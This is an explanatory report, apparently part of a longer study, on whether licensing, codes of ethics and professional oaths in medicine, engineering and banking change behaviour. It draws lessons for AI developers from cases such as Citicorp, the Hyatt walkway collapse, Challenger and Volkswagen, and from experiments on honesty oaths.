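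Licensing tends to raise pay. Anderson and colleagues cite estimates that licensed workers in general earn 11–18% more than unlicensed ones, presumably because the rules limit how many people can compete. They found no sign that the midwifery laws reduced the number of professional midwives, but they had no figures for the untrained neighbours and relatives who had also delivered babies. The supply of doctors did shrink in the Flexner period, and the reforms worsened the shortage in rural areas.

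Stricter licensing does not necessarily bring further benefits. Anderson and colleagues describe a study which found that US Air Force recruits from the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work cost more in those states. Studies of stricter limits on nurses and nurse-midwives also found little effect on babies' health. Licensing midwives was different because they had not been regulated at all before. Licensing AI developers would also start from no regulation, but it is unclear whether their work has any equivalent of hand-washing.

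### Bad students and lenient boards

It is harder to measure whether medicine gains anything by policing conduct as well as competence. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 doctors who had clean records and had graduated from the same three medical schools at about the same time. Researchers who did not know which doctors had been disciplined searched their student files for signs of unprofessional behaviour.

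They found it in the files of 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others. After adjustment for sex, specialty, entrance-test scores and failed courses, doctors with such a record had three times the odds of later discipline. The strongest predictor was severe irresponsibility, such as repeatedly missing clinic or failing to follow up on patients. Doctors with that history had 8.5 times the odds, but only 24 of the 704 doctors were in that group, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 40.

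Poor academic performance predicted discipline less well than unprofessional behaviour at medical school did. Papadakis and colleagues attributed 26% of the disciplinary cases to unprofessional behaviour, 7% to failed courses in the first two years and 1% to low entrance-test scores. Each percentage is the share of cases that would be prevented by removing that factor, if the factor were a cause.

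At least 74% of the violations the boards punished involved unprofessional behaviour, such as drug use or fraud, and only 6% were clearly incompetence or ill health. Their decisions therefore do not show that character matters more than competence. A study of patients' deaths might have ranked the two differently.

The study did not test ethics teaching either. It found that unreliable students were more likely to get into trouble as doctors, which is a reason to watch students closely but doesn't show that an ethics course would change them. Missing clinic also has little to do with the courage to refuse a harmful order, which is what people usually want from an ethical AI engineer.

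It would also be unfair to expel students because of their files. Suppose that 1 student in 100 eventually faces a disciplinary board. At the rates in the study, about 2% of the students with a bad record would face one, compared with 0.8% of the rest. A school that expelled every student with a bad record would lose about 98 future doctors with clean careers for every two who would have been disciplined.

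The boards have long been a weak point. Flexner complained in 1910 that politicians used board seats as rewards. He described a Chicago school that had no laboratory teaching and no hospital, but whose graduates had done better on state board exams in 1906 than those of any other school in the city. Nearly a century later, boards nationwide disciplined 0.3% of about 725,000 practising doctors, or roughly 2,200. Most doctors may deserve their clean records, but Papadakis and colleagues acknowledge that boards may act only in the most extreme cases.

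### Research rules after Nuremberg and Tuskegee

Competent doctors committed some of the worst medical abuses of the 20th century. In December 1946 an American military court in Nuremberg put 23 people on trial, 20 of them doctors, mainly over experiments on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. Doctors had kept some prisoners in freezing water and deliberately infected others with typhus. The court convicted 16 defendants and sentenced seven of them to death. In their judgment of August 1947, the judges also set out what became the Nuremberg Code, a list of ten conditions for experiments on human beings, starting with the subject's voluntary consent.

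Germany's interior ministry had issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent, but nobody enforced them in the camps. The Nuremberg Code had a similar weakness, because it was part of a judgment and no country had to adopt it. Many American researchers assumed it had little to do with them.

In 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, which gave doctors fuller guidance on research. A 1975 revision called for an independent committee to review each experiment, but the association could not punish anyone who ignored the declaration.

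Binding rules in the United States followed a series of scandals. Congress required consent in most drug trials in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. The next year, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. New York's licensing authorities found two doctors guilty of unprofessional conduct and suspended their licences for a year, but then reduced the penalty to probation. Cancer researchers soon elected one of them president of their national association. In 1966 the US Public Health Service began to require committee review of the research it funded at other institutions.

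The same service was running a far worse study of its own. From 1932 its doctors had followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. They did not tell the men their diagnosis, and they withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The study continued for 24 years after the Declaration of Geneva, and the doctors published their results in medical journals.

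Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the service, complained about the study in 1966. A panel made up almost entirely of doctors reviewed it in 1969 and decided it should continue. This review did not protect the subjects, because the reviewers shared the researchers' assumptions. The study ended only in 1972, after Buxtun took the story to the press.

Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which made review boards a legal condition of federal health funding for research on people and set up a commission to work out the principles behind the rules. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) named respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires informed consent, and beneficence requires researchers to weigh the risks against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks, and the commission cited Tuskegee as an example of researchers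 burdening people who were already disadvantaged.

The law put pressure on institutions as well as individual researchers, because a university without a review board could lose its grants. The Food and Drug Administration requires a board's approval for trials of new medicines, so drug companies that pay for their own trials need it too. Neither rule covered Facebook in 2012, so the company did not have to ask a review board before it altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to find out whether the changes would affect their moods.

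## How did engineering make its ethics binding, and where did that fail?

In the United States, engineering made its ethics binding by requiring a licensed engineer to seal the plans for structures such as bridges and schools. The seal shows who is responsible, and an engineer who was grossly negligent can lose her licence. But most American engineers have no licence, because the law exempts people who design their employer's own products, and an AI model is usually such a product.

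### What the seal commits an engineer to

In Texas, an applicant for an engineering licence typically needs an engineering degree, four years of practice, passing scores on the board's exams and good character. Once licensed, she gets a seal with her name on it, which the Texas Legislature's *Texas Engineering Practice Act* requires her to put on every plan, specification and report she issues for a project in the state. Officials who enforce the building rules may not accept plans without a seal. Anyone who wants to put up a large building must find an engineer willing to seal the plans, and an engineer who refuses can hold up the project.

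The board can reprimand an engineer, or suspend or revoke her licence, for gross negligence, incompetence or misconduct. It can also fine her up to $5,000 a day for each violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of a skyscraper, so the main threat is losing her livelihood.

Under the Missouri law at issue in the Missouri Court of Appeals case *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), an engineer who sealed any plan was responsible for the whole engineering project unless she attached a sealed statement disclaiming the other documents. She could delegate work but remained responsible for it. Sealing plans that neither she nor anyone under her immediate supervision had prepared was a crime.

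Architects also use seals, and some now have AI systems draft part of the work. The Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a language model cites a fire-safety rule that is not in the local building code, and the architect seals the documents without looking it up. An architect who accepts AI output without evaluating it has not exercised the control that her seal certifies.

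A licensed engineer's first duty is to protect the public's safety, health and welfare. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) includes this duty in its code of ethics, and many state licensing boards have written it into their rules. An engineer who puts a client's deadline ahead of public safety can therefore lose her licence as well as her membership of the society.

### The Quebec Bridge and the New London school

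On 29 August 1907 the southern half of the Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River during construction, killing 75 workers. The designers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight of the steel. Inspectors had noticed parts of the bridge bending, but the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, was in New York, and his warning to add no more load did not reach the site in time. A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the bridge company's chief designer.

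Canadian engineers later created a ritual with words by Rudyard Kipling. Since 1925, new engineers have promised not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass, and have received an iron ring to wear on the working hand. There is no good evidence for the popular story that the first rings were made from the wreck of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed 18 years before the ritual began. The oath carries no penalties. The binding rules came separately, in licensing laws that most provinces passed in the early 1920s.

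Texas acted much faster. In March 1937, natural gas exploded under a school in New London and killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. The school had tapped an oil company's waste gas to save money on heating, and nobody could smell the leak. Legislators worried that the public could not tell who was qualified to practise engineering. They passed a licensing law as emergency legislation, and the governor signed it on 28 May, according to *The Texas Engineering License* (Lessons of the 1937 Texas School Explosion, 2013).

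By then 40 states already licensed some or all of their engineers. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, from the Texas Section of the American Society of Civil Engineers, names only one other disaster that prompted a state to act, the 1928 failure of California's St. Francis Dam, which killed about 400 people. Disasters explain when two states acted, but licensing had spread widely without them.

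### An engineer reports his own mistake

The Citicorp tower in Manhattan has 59 storeys and stands on four tall columns, one at the middle of each side, because a church occupied one corner of the site. The structural engineer, William LeMessurier, supported the floors with huge V-shaped steel braces. In June 1978, the year after the tower was completed, a student telephoned with a question about the columns. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes how the call led LeMessurier to recheck the braces. The city's building code required calculations only for wind that hit a side squarely. When he calculated the effect of diagonal wind, the strain in half of the braces was 40% higher.

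The joints between the steel members were at greater risk than the braces. Wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts carry only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises to 140, the weight still presses with 75, so the bolts must carry 65. A 40% increase in the wind's pull therefore raises the load on the bolts by 160%, the figure LeMessurier reached.

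The engineer had specified welded joints, which would have been strong enough, but his New York office had accepted the steel contractor's proposal to use cheaper bolts. By his new figures, each joint needed 14 bolts, but the builders had fitted four, according to Holland in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*. The engineer calculated that a storm strong enough to destroy the tower occurred about once every 55 years. If a power cut stopped the machine that damped the building's swaying, a storm of a strength expected every 16 years would be enough.

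LeMessurier considered saying nothing. Besides him, only a wind expert he had consulted understood the full danger, and LeMessurier was sure the man would keep quiet. His insurer warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else. But within days he had told the architect and the bank, and on 8 August he told the city. Welders worked at night until October, covering more than 200 joints with steel plates. A hurricane headed for New York on 1 September and then turned out to sea. The bank accepted $2 million from LeMessurier's side and never sued, and city officials praised his candour.

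The licensing board played no part in this. LeMessurier later told his students at Harvard that engineers owe society some self-sacrifice in return for a licence and the respect that comes with it. This belief may well have influenced him, though he said this years afterwards, in a story that reflects well on him. He also had reason to stay silent, because he expected disclosure to bring lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace, whereas silence would have done him no harm until a storm came. Leslie Robertson, the engineer who advised on the repairs, doubted that every engineer would have done the same as LeMessurier.

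LeMessurier also broke part of the profession's code. As Kremer points out in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, NSPE requires engineers to make only truthful public statements. The bank told the press there was no danger, and LeMessurier supplied the half-truth about new wind data that made this plausible. Officials planned to evacuate 156 city blocks in a storm but did not tell the people who lived and worked there. NSPE's ethics board later considered a nearly identical case in *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern but concluded that engineers may not withhold critical information from thousands of people in danger.

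Other engineers learned nothing from the mistake for 17 years. Kremer adds that LeMessurier told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1996 that he knew of another fifty-storey building likely to collapse, and that he would not name it. If he meant it, he was violating the duty that ethics textbooks admire him for fulfilling.

Kremer also questions the account of how the error happened. New York had required engineers to allow for wind from any direction until it adopted a new building code in 1968. A senior colleague told Kremer that LeMessurier had considered diagonal wind early in the design and dismissed it, and that LeMessurier's own office had approved the bolts in principle.

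The danger to the Citicorp tower may not have been real. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) compared head-on and diagonal wind, using modern methods and wind-tunnel data from a building of similar proportions. Dat Duthinh, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises the result in NIST's *Blown Away*: if the tower was safe in head-on wind, it was also safe in diagonal wind, whether its joints were bolted or welded. He later studied results from the original wind-tunnel tests, and in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* he traces the alarm to a simplification common in the 1970s, adding the forces on two sides of the building as if both peaked at the same moment.

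LeMessurier could not have known this, and he was right to act on the figures he had. But the repairs may not have saved anyone, so the case is weaker evidence that professional ethics reduces harm than its fame suggests.

### Two engineers lose their licences

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* draws a parallel with Citicorp, because in both cases a steel contractor had asked to change a connection and the engineers had not reviewed the change properly.

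In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, and each walkway hung from the rods separately. The fabricator, Havens, found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods. The upper set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the lower set would hang the second-floor walkway from the one above. The upper rods would carry no more weight than before, but the fourth-floor walkway's connections to them would have to support both walkways.

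The change doubled the load on the fourth-floor walkway's connections. The original design gave them only 60% of the strength the city's building code required, and as built they had 31%.

Nobody at the engineering firm had done the necessary calculations. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, said he had expected Havens to design the connections, but his drawings made them look finished, and Havens treated them as finished. When a technician at his firm asked about the change, Duncan said it was basically the same as the old design. He also assured the architect that it was safe.

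The firm had another chance to find the error. During construction, part of the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid the engineers extra to check the whole atrium. Duncan's boss, Jack Gillum, promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The engineers checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Gillum's seal was on the structural drawings. He argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, and that he could not be held responsible for Havens's later drawings because he had no authority over its staff. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected these arguments because under state law his seal covered the whole project, regardless of custom. It upheld the revocation of both men's licences and of their firm's certificate.

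The court also accepted a definition of gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which excludes honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness. It does not require that anyone be hurt. The court held that the board could have disciplined the two men even if the walkways had never fallen.

The board filed its complaint two and a half years after the collapse, and it probably could not have learned of the faulty connections earlier. The licence made it clear who was responsible and kept Duncan and Gillum from sealing another building in Missouri, but it did not make them do the calculation.

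### Challenger and Volkswagen

Duncan could have stopped the Hyatt change by refusing to approve it. Engineers in large organisations often have less power. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The boosters' rubber seals stiffened in the cold, and the forecast was far below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers met privately. One of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. A seal failed soon after ignition, and all seven astronauts died.

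Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the Challenger launch, did what a code of ethics requires of an engineer. His objection didn't stop the launch because his signature wasn't needed, and a manager signed the company's new recommendation to launch. A rule that a licensed engineer must approve every launch might have helped, but perhaps not much, because the vice-president for engineering was also an engineer and changed his mind under pressure from his colleagues.

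Volkswagen's engineers built the harmful product themselves. In about 2006, they could not get a new diesel engine to meet American pollution limits within the company's constraints, so they wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some engineers objected, but a supervisor told them to carry on and not get caught, according to the facts Volkswagen admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The company put the software into about 11 million cars.

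University researchers in West Virginia measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars while driving and exposed the gap between those readings and the test results. An American court sentenced one of the engineers, James Liang, to 40 months in prison, and the company paid billions of dollars in penalties. These punishments came from criminal law and pollution law, which applied to both Volkswagen and its staff. No licensing board could have punished the engineers, because they did not need a licence.

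### The industrial exemption

Most engineers at American manufacturers, like those at Volkswagen, do not need a licence. The rule that exempts them is called the industrial exemption. In Texas it covers a company's full-time employees when they research, develop, design or make the company's own products, which the Texas Legislature expressly says include software and semiconductors. An engineer who trains an AI model for her employer therefore does not need a licence, though she would need one to design a bridge for a city.

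According to NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions*, 53 US states and territories have licensing exemptions of some kind, and Design World reports that the great majority of practising American engineers have no licence. The United States offered a licensing exam in software engineering for a few years, but hardly anyone took it.

The exemption has a reasonable basis. A carmaker can crash a prototype and correct the design before it sells any cars, but a new bridge can't be tested at full scale until it is built. Manufacturers are also liable for their products, and usually have more money to compensate victims than any of their engineers. ASME (2014), the society for mechanical engineers, supported the exemption, arguing that ending it would not further improve public health and welfare. It was willing to reconsider if the states made it easier for engineers licensed in one state to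 practise in another.

NSPE takes the opposite view in *Licensure Exemptions* (2023), which calls for a licence for every engineer in charge of work that could affect public safety. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain from such a rule, but it can cite at least one accident in support. In September 2018, a series of gas explosions around Lawrence, Massachusetts, killed one person and put 21 in hospital. Crews had shut down an old gas main with pressure sensors still attached. As the pressure in that main fell, the control equipment forced more gas into the pipes serving homes.

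Massachusetts did not require a licensed engineer to seal a gas company's plans. Federal investigators criticised this exemption, as School of PE's *Why We Do Not See Licensed Automobile Engineer* (2022) recounts, and the state soon ended it for risky gas work. School of PE sells courses for the licensing exam, so it has a financial interest in promoting licensing. A licensed engineer might have noticed the sensors, but licensing does not guarantee that errors are caught, since two licensed engineers had missed the connections at the Hyatt.

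For a technology built inside companies, the exemption removes the seal's most useful feature, which is that a manager needs the engineer's signature. An engineer at an AI company can object to a release, as Boisjoly objected to the launch, but her manager can proceed without her, and she has no licence to lose if she gives in. The Texas board can still require a licensed engineer to design and seal particular manufactured products when necessary for public safety. Since the exemption counts software as a product, the board could arguably apply such a rule to an AI system without a new law.

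### Do engineering licences reduce failures?

There seems to be no study of engineers like the one that linked midwives' licences to fewer maternal deaths. Such a study may be possible, because states began to license engineers at different times, starting with Wyoming in 1907. But collapses of large structures are much rarer than maternal deaths were, so even if licensing prevented half of them, the effect might not show up clearly in one state's records.

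States also tended to introduce licensing alongside other safety measures. After the St. Francis Dam failed, California created a registration board for civil engineers and a dam safety programme. After the New London school explosion, Texas licensed engineers and became the first state to require a smell in natural gas, according to the ASCE Texas Section's *New London School Explosion*. If deaths from gas explosions later fell in Texas, the smell would be a more likely cause than licensing, since anyone in a building can notice it and leave.

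The same difficulty arises with ordinary buildings. A city that requires sealed plans usually also has a building code and site inspections. Insurers set their own requirements, and steel and calculation methods have improved. Any of these could explain why few modern buildings fall down. NSPE concedes that a licence does not guarantee safety.

Engineers may not need a licence for their work to be safe. Most of the engineers who design airliners work for manufacturers and need no state licence, yet flying is one of the safest ways to travel. Regulators have to certify each new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and investigators publish the causes of crashes so that other companies can fix the same fault. But certification works only if someone independent does the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator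 had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

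## Do codes of ethics and oaths change what people do?

Codes of ethics and oaths sometimes change behaviour a little, but nobody has shown that either makes AI safer. Giving software engineers a code made no detectable difference to what they said they would do. The evidence for promises is slightly better. People cheated less in an online game after promising to be honest, and Dutch bankers pushed loans less often when a customer mentioned the bankers' oath. None of these experiments took place at an AI company or measured harm, which is the highest of the four levels of evidence.

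### Eleven dilemmas for software engineers

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the ACM code influences software engineers' decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine starting as lead developer at an invented company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

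All participants then faced the same 11 dilemmas. Most came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum, about subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. One dilemma resembled a real dispute between two self-driving car companies. In it, the developer could copy company data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Another resembled Volkswagen's emissions cheating. For each dilemma, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

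The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or for professionals. In the personal drive case, 84% of professionals chose to stay late, both among those who had seen the code and among those who had not. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

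Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Almost all had the attitude an ethics code tries to instil, but about two in five would still have helped to cheat a pollution test. An AI company that surveyed its engineers about their values could get similarly reassuring answers and learn little about what they would do.

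The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the code had cut the share willing to write the cheating software from 38% to about 14%. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment in the eight years since.

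The comparison also made it harder for the code to show an effect. Both groups had just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the ACM code adds to a general statement about ethics rather than to no statement at all. The participants also did not hear of any penalty for breaking the code. They may have read it carelessly, although the researchers tracked how the students used the web page, and excluding two who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

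These results belong to the second level of evidence, stated choices. The researchers first tried interviewing people in person about ethical decisions at work, but the interviewees could not recall any or did not want to discuss them. A questionnaire avoids this embarrassment, but people answer it without the pressure of a manager or a deadline.

One smaller finding has attracted interest because it suggests that knowing about a similar scandal might work better than a code. After the questionnaire, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Of the 44 who did not mention it, 12 had been willing. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in 77 samples. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they could see how their own choices resemble notorious cases.

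This may be right, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who followed the story may already have cared more about such issues, or may have remembered that the company got caught. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not check the result among professionals.

Critics of voluntary ethics have relied heavily on the main result. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, cite it in arguing that AI developers need legal regulation, and add that several other studies also found that guidelines alone had no effect on professionals' decisions. The evidence is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies, mostly of business, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that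 found no significant effect. In computing, they cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, which found that codes did little to deter staff from offences such as hacking and bank fraud, and that a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

Better support for Corrêa and colleagues' argument comes from interviews that other researchers held at three Finnish health-care start-ups. The staff sometimes worried about ethical questions but had no clear way of dealing with them in their products. For example, they regarded transparency as a goal but did not formally work towards it. One interviewee described the team's responsibility as keeping the project on schedule. A code is unlikely to influence decisions if nothing in the working day prompts staff to consult it.

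### Twenty-one promises in a tax game

Taking an oath is more demanding than being subject to a code, because the person has to make the promise herself. The largest experiment on the subject is a megastudy, which tests many measures at once on the same population. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a short online game about paying tax.

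Participants sorted numbers into odd and even over four rounds and earned a penny for every second left on the clock, averaging 49p in total. They then reported their income, and the researchers took 35% of the reported amount and gave it to the Red Cross. Lying carried no penalty, so someone who had earned 49p and reported nothing kept an extra 17p.

One group of 953 people made no promise. Everyone else had the chance to make one of 21 promises by ticking a box or retyping the words, and about 98% did. Expert researchers had proposed 98 ideas and chosen the 20 most promising, and the team added a plain promise to give honest information. The table shows some of the results.

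| What participants promised or acknowledged | Average share of income declared | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| They would give honest information in the study (the plain promise) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| They would be honest when reporting their income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Misreporting was forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Misreporting would take money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
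| Misreporting was a fraudulent way to get money | 88.2% | 22.2% |
| They were honest people | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| They swore "upon my honor" to be honest | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| They would be honest to earn their fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 promises significantly raised the share of income that people declared, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective promise was specifically about reporting income from the sorting task, and it cut the tax lost to cheating from 21.9% to 11.6%. The largest of 21 estimates is usually partly due to luck, and when the researchers corrected for this, the promise's estimated effect fell from 8.5 points to 7.4.

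The successful promises mostly made it harder for people to pretend they weren't cheating. They stated the rule, defined dishonesty or named the person's next action. Appeals to honour, good character or trust did little. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the research, said in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* that anyone who wants people to keep a promise should make it clear.

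This is discouraging for many of the oaths proposed for scientists. A promise to put humanity first, as Popper wanted, is more like the appeals to honour and trust than like the promise about the sorting task. Suskind's clause against tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse is closer to the kind that worked.

But the evidence that wording matters is weaker than the table suggests. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the other 20 promises did significantly better than the plain one. The researchers who helped design the promises predicted the ranking no better than members of the public did, and a promise written by ChatGPT scored higher than 13 of the 19 alternatives that experts wrote. A committee drafting an oath for AI engineers should probably test several versions before choosing one.

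Timing made a small difference. People who promised immediately before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it on average, compared with 85.0% for those who promised before the sorting task. If an oath weakens within a few minutes, one taken at graduation may have little effect ten years later, when an engineer has to decide whether to release a model. Canadian engineers at least have the iron ring as a daily reminder of their promise.

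The game measured observed behaviour, the third level of evidence, but in a setting unlike an engineer's. Only pennies were at stake, and nobody pressured the participants to cheat. They also knew the honest answer, because the researchers had just told them how much they had earned. An engineer who has to say whether a model is safe may not know the answer, and her manager may prefer the wrong one.

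Zickfeld and colleagues did not test whether a promise works better than the same words without a promise, so a notice saying that misreporting was forbidden might have done just as well. They warn that the results may not carry over to real tax returns, where people have far more money at stake.

Earlier research gives reason for caution. Researchers who pooled 124 results on oaths, pledges and honour codes found an average effect on honesty of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. The effect fell to about a seventh after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Experiments outside the laboratory on tax evasion, cheating in exams and insurance fraud have had mixed or null results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that an oath reduced dishonesty slightly overall, but in one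 of its experiments people who took the oath cheated more.

An oath's effect may also depend on the kind of lie. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which future managers could sign an oath to tell the truth before sending a message to another player. Without the oath, 56% of their messages were dishonest, compared with 41% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that left both players better off. An engineer who plays down a bad test result may well believe her lie benefits everyone, because she thinks the product will help its users and the fault will probably never matter.

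### The Dutch banker's oath

The Dutch financial sector has an oath that goes further than anything yet proposed for AI engineers. Since January 2015, the law has required everyone who works in the sector to swear or promise, at a ceremony arranged by their employer, to work ethically and with care. They also promise to weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and to put the customer's interests at the centre. They sign the text, and a disciplinary body can rule against bank employees who break it.

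In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) studied how bank staff behaved about five years later. They sent 51 trained mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each shopper claimed to want a car for €8,000 and to be thinking of borrowing the money, but mentioned having €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it. The Dutch institute for household budgeting would have advised such a customer to keep about €3,800 in reserve, and the rest would have covered the car. A loan would have cost the customer interest and fees, and earned money for the bank.

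At a third of the branches, chosen at random, the shopper only asked for advice. At another third, she first complained that her own bank cared more about profits than customers, and asked how this one protected its customers' interests. At the rest, she said she had heard about the banker's oath and asked what it was for. After each visit, the shopper recorded how strongly the adviser had recommended each option, the loan and the savings.

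| What the shopper asked about first | Recommended the loan more strongly | Recommended both equally | Recommended savings more strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 of 67 | 3 | 33 |
| Customers' interests | 24 of 67 | 8 | 35 |
| The banker's oath | 20 of 67 | 12 | 35 |

Without a reminder, 46.3% of the advisers put the loan first. When the shopper asked about the oath, 29.9% did, a statistically significant drop. When the shopper asked about customers' interests, 35.8% did, a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

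Fewer advisers recommended the loan when asked about the oath, but most of the change came from advisers favouring neither option. Only two more recommended savings over the loan, and the average strength of the advice did not change significantly. The reminder seems to have stopped some advisers from promoting the loan without leading them to tell the customer that she did not need to borrow.

Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that the oath does more than remind advisers of customers' interests, because only the question about the oath had a significant effect. This inference is weak. The results for the two questions differed by four advisers out of 67, which could easily be chance, so an ordinary question about customers' interests might work nearly as well.

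More importantly, every adviser in the study had already sworn the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder, not the effect of swearing it. Among the advisers who heard no reminder, 31 pushed an unnecessary loan despite having promised to put customers first. More of them might have done so without the oath, but the law covered the whole sector, so there was nobody to compare them with. A government could test an oath for AI developers by introducing it at some companies a year before the others, much as American states licensed midwives at different times.

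The reminder may also have worked for reasons unrelated to conscience. A customer who knows about the oath might seem better informed about money, or more likely to complain. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals which explanation they found most likely. About 30% chose the risk of a complaint, 25% a sense of moral obligation, 22% a reminder of the customer's interests, and 20% the customer's apparent knowledge. If the complaint explanation is right, the advisers were responding to the threat of enforcement.

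Before the results were known, 122 Dutch officials from bodies such as the central bank, the financial markets regulator and the finance ministry predicted them. They overestimated how much advisers would favour loans and how much reminders would help. On a scale from −6 (only savings) to 6 (only the loan), they thought that mentioning the oath would move the average advice by 1.5 points towards savings. The actual shift was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When 502 working people were asked, they predicted about 0.6. Weitzel and Kirchler speculate that regulators want to believe both that the industry behaves badly when left alone and that their own measures correct this. The same bias could affect people who write codes for AI, which is a good reason not to rely on expert surveys about what would help.

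Despite its limits, this is the most realistic of the experiments. Its subjects were professionals at work whose employer's interest conflicted with a customer's, and they did not know they were being studied. It reaches the third level of evidence but not the fourth, because the shoppers never took out a loan, so nobody could lose money.

An AI company would have trouble copying the reminder, because its engineers seldom meet the people who use their models. It could instead put the reminder on a form that the engineer in charge of testing must sign just before a release, stating that her team ran certain named tests and that the report includes every failure. Like the promise that worked in the tax game, this one would be specific and made at the last moment. The signature would resemble a structural engineer's seal, except that the signer would not need a licence. Nobody seems to have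 tested this in an experiment, although a company with frequent releases could easily do so by asking for the signature on half of them.

### Does enforcement matter more than the code?

Bankers who break the Dutch oath can be penalized, but they rarely are. The body that enforces it ruled in 3 cases in 2016, 11 in 2017, 24 in 2018 and 21 in 2019, among some 87,000 bank employees. Even in 2018, that was about one ruling for every 3,600 employees, compared with about one for every 330 American doctors. The finance professionals Weitzel and Kirchler surveyed typically thought a customer would complain about only one breach in ten.

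Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, pooled the results of earlier studies of business codes, looking separately at judgements, intentions and actual behaviour. She found that codes had a significant positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and visible support from top managers. Her results are a reason to enforce a code, but they do not confirm the common assumption that an unenforced code is worthless.

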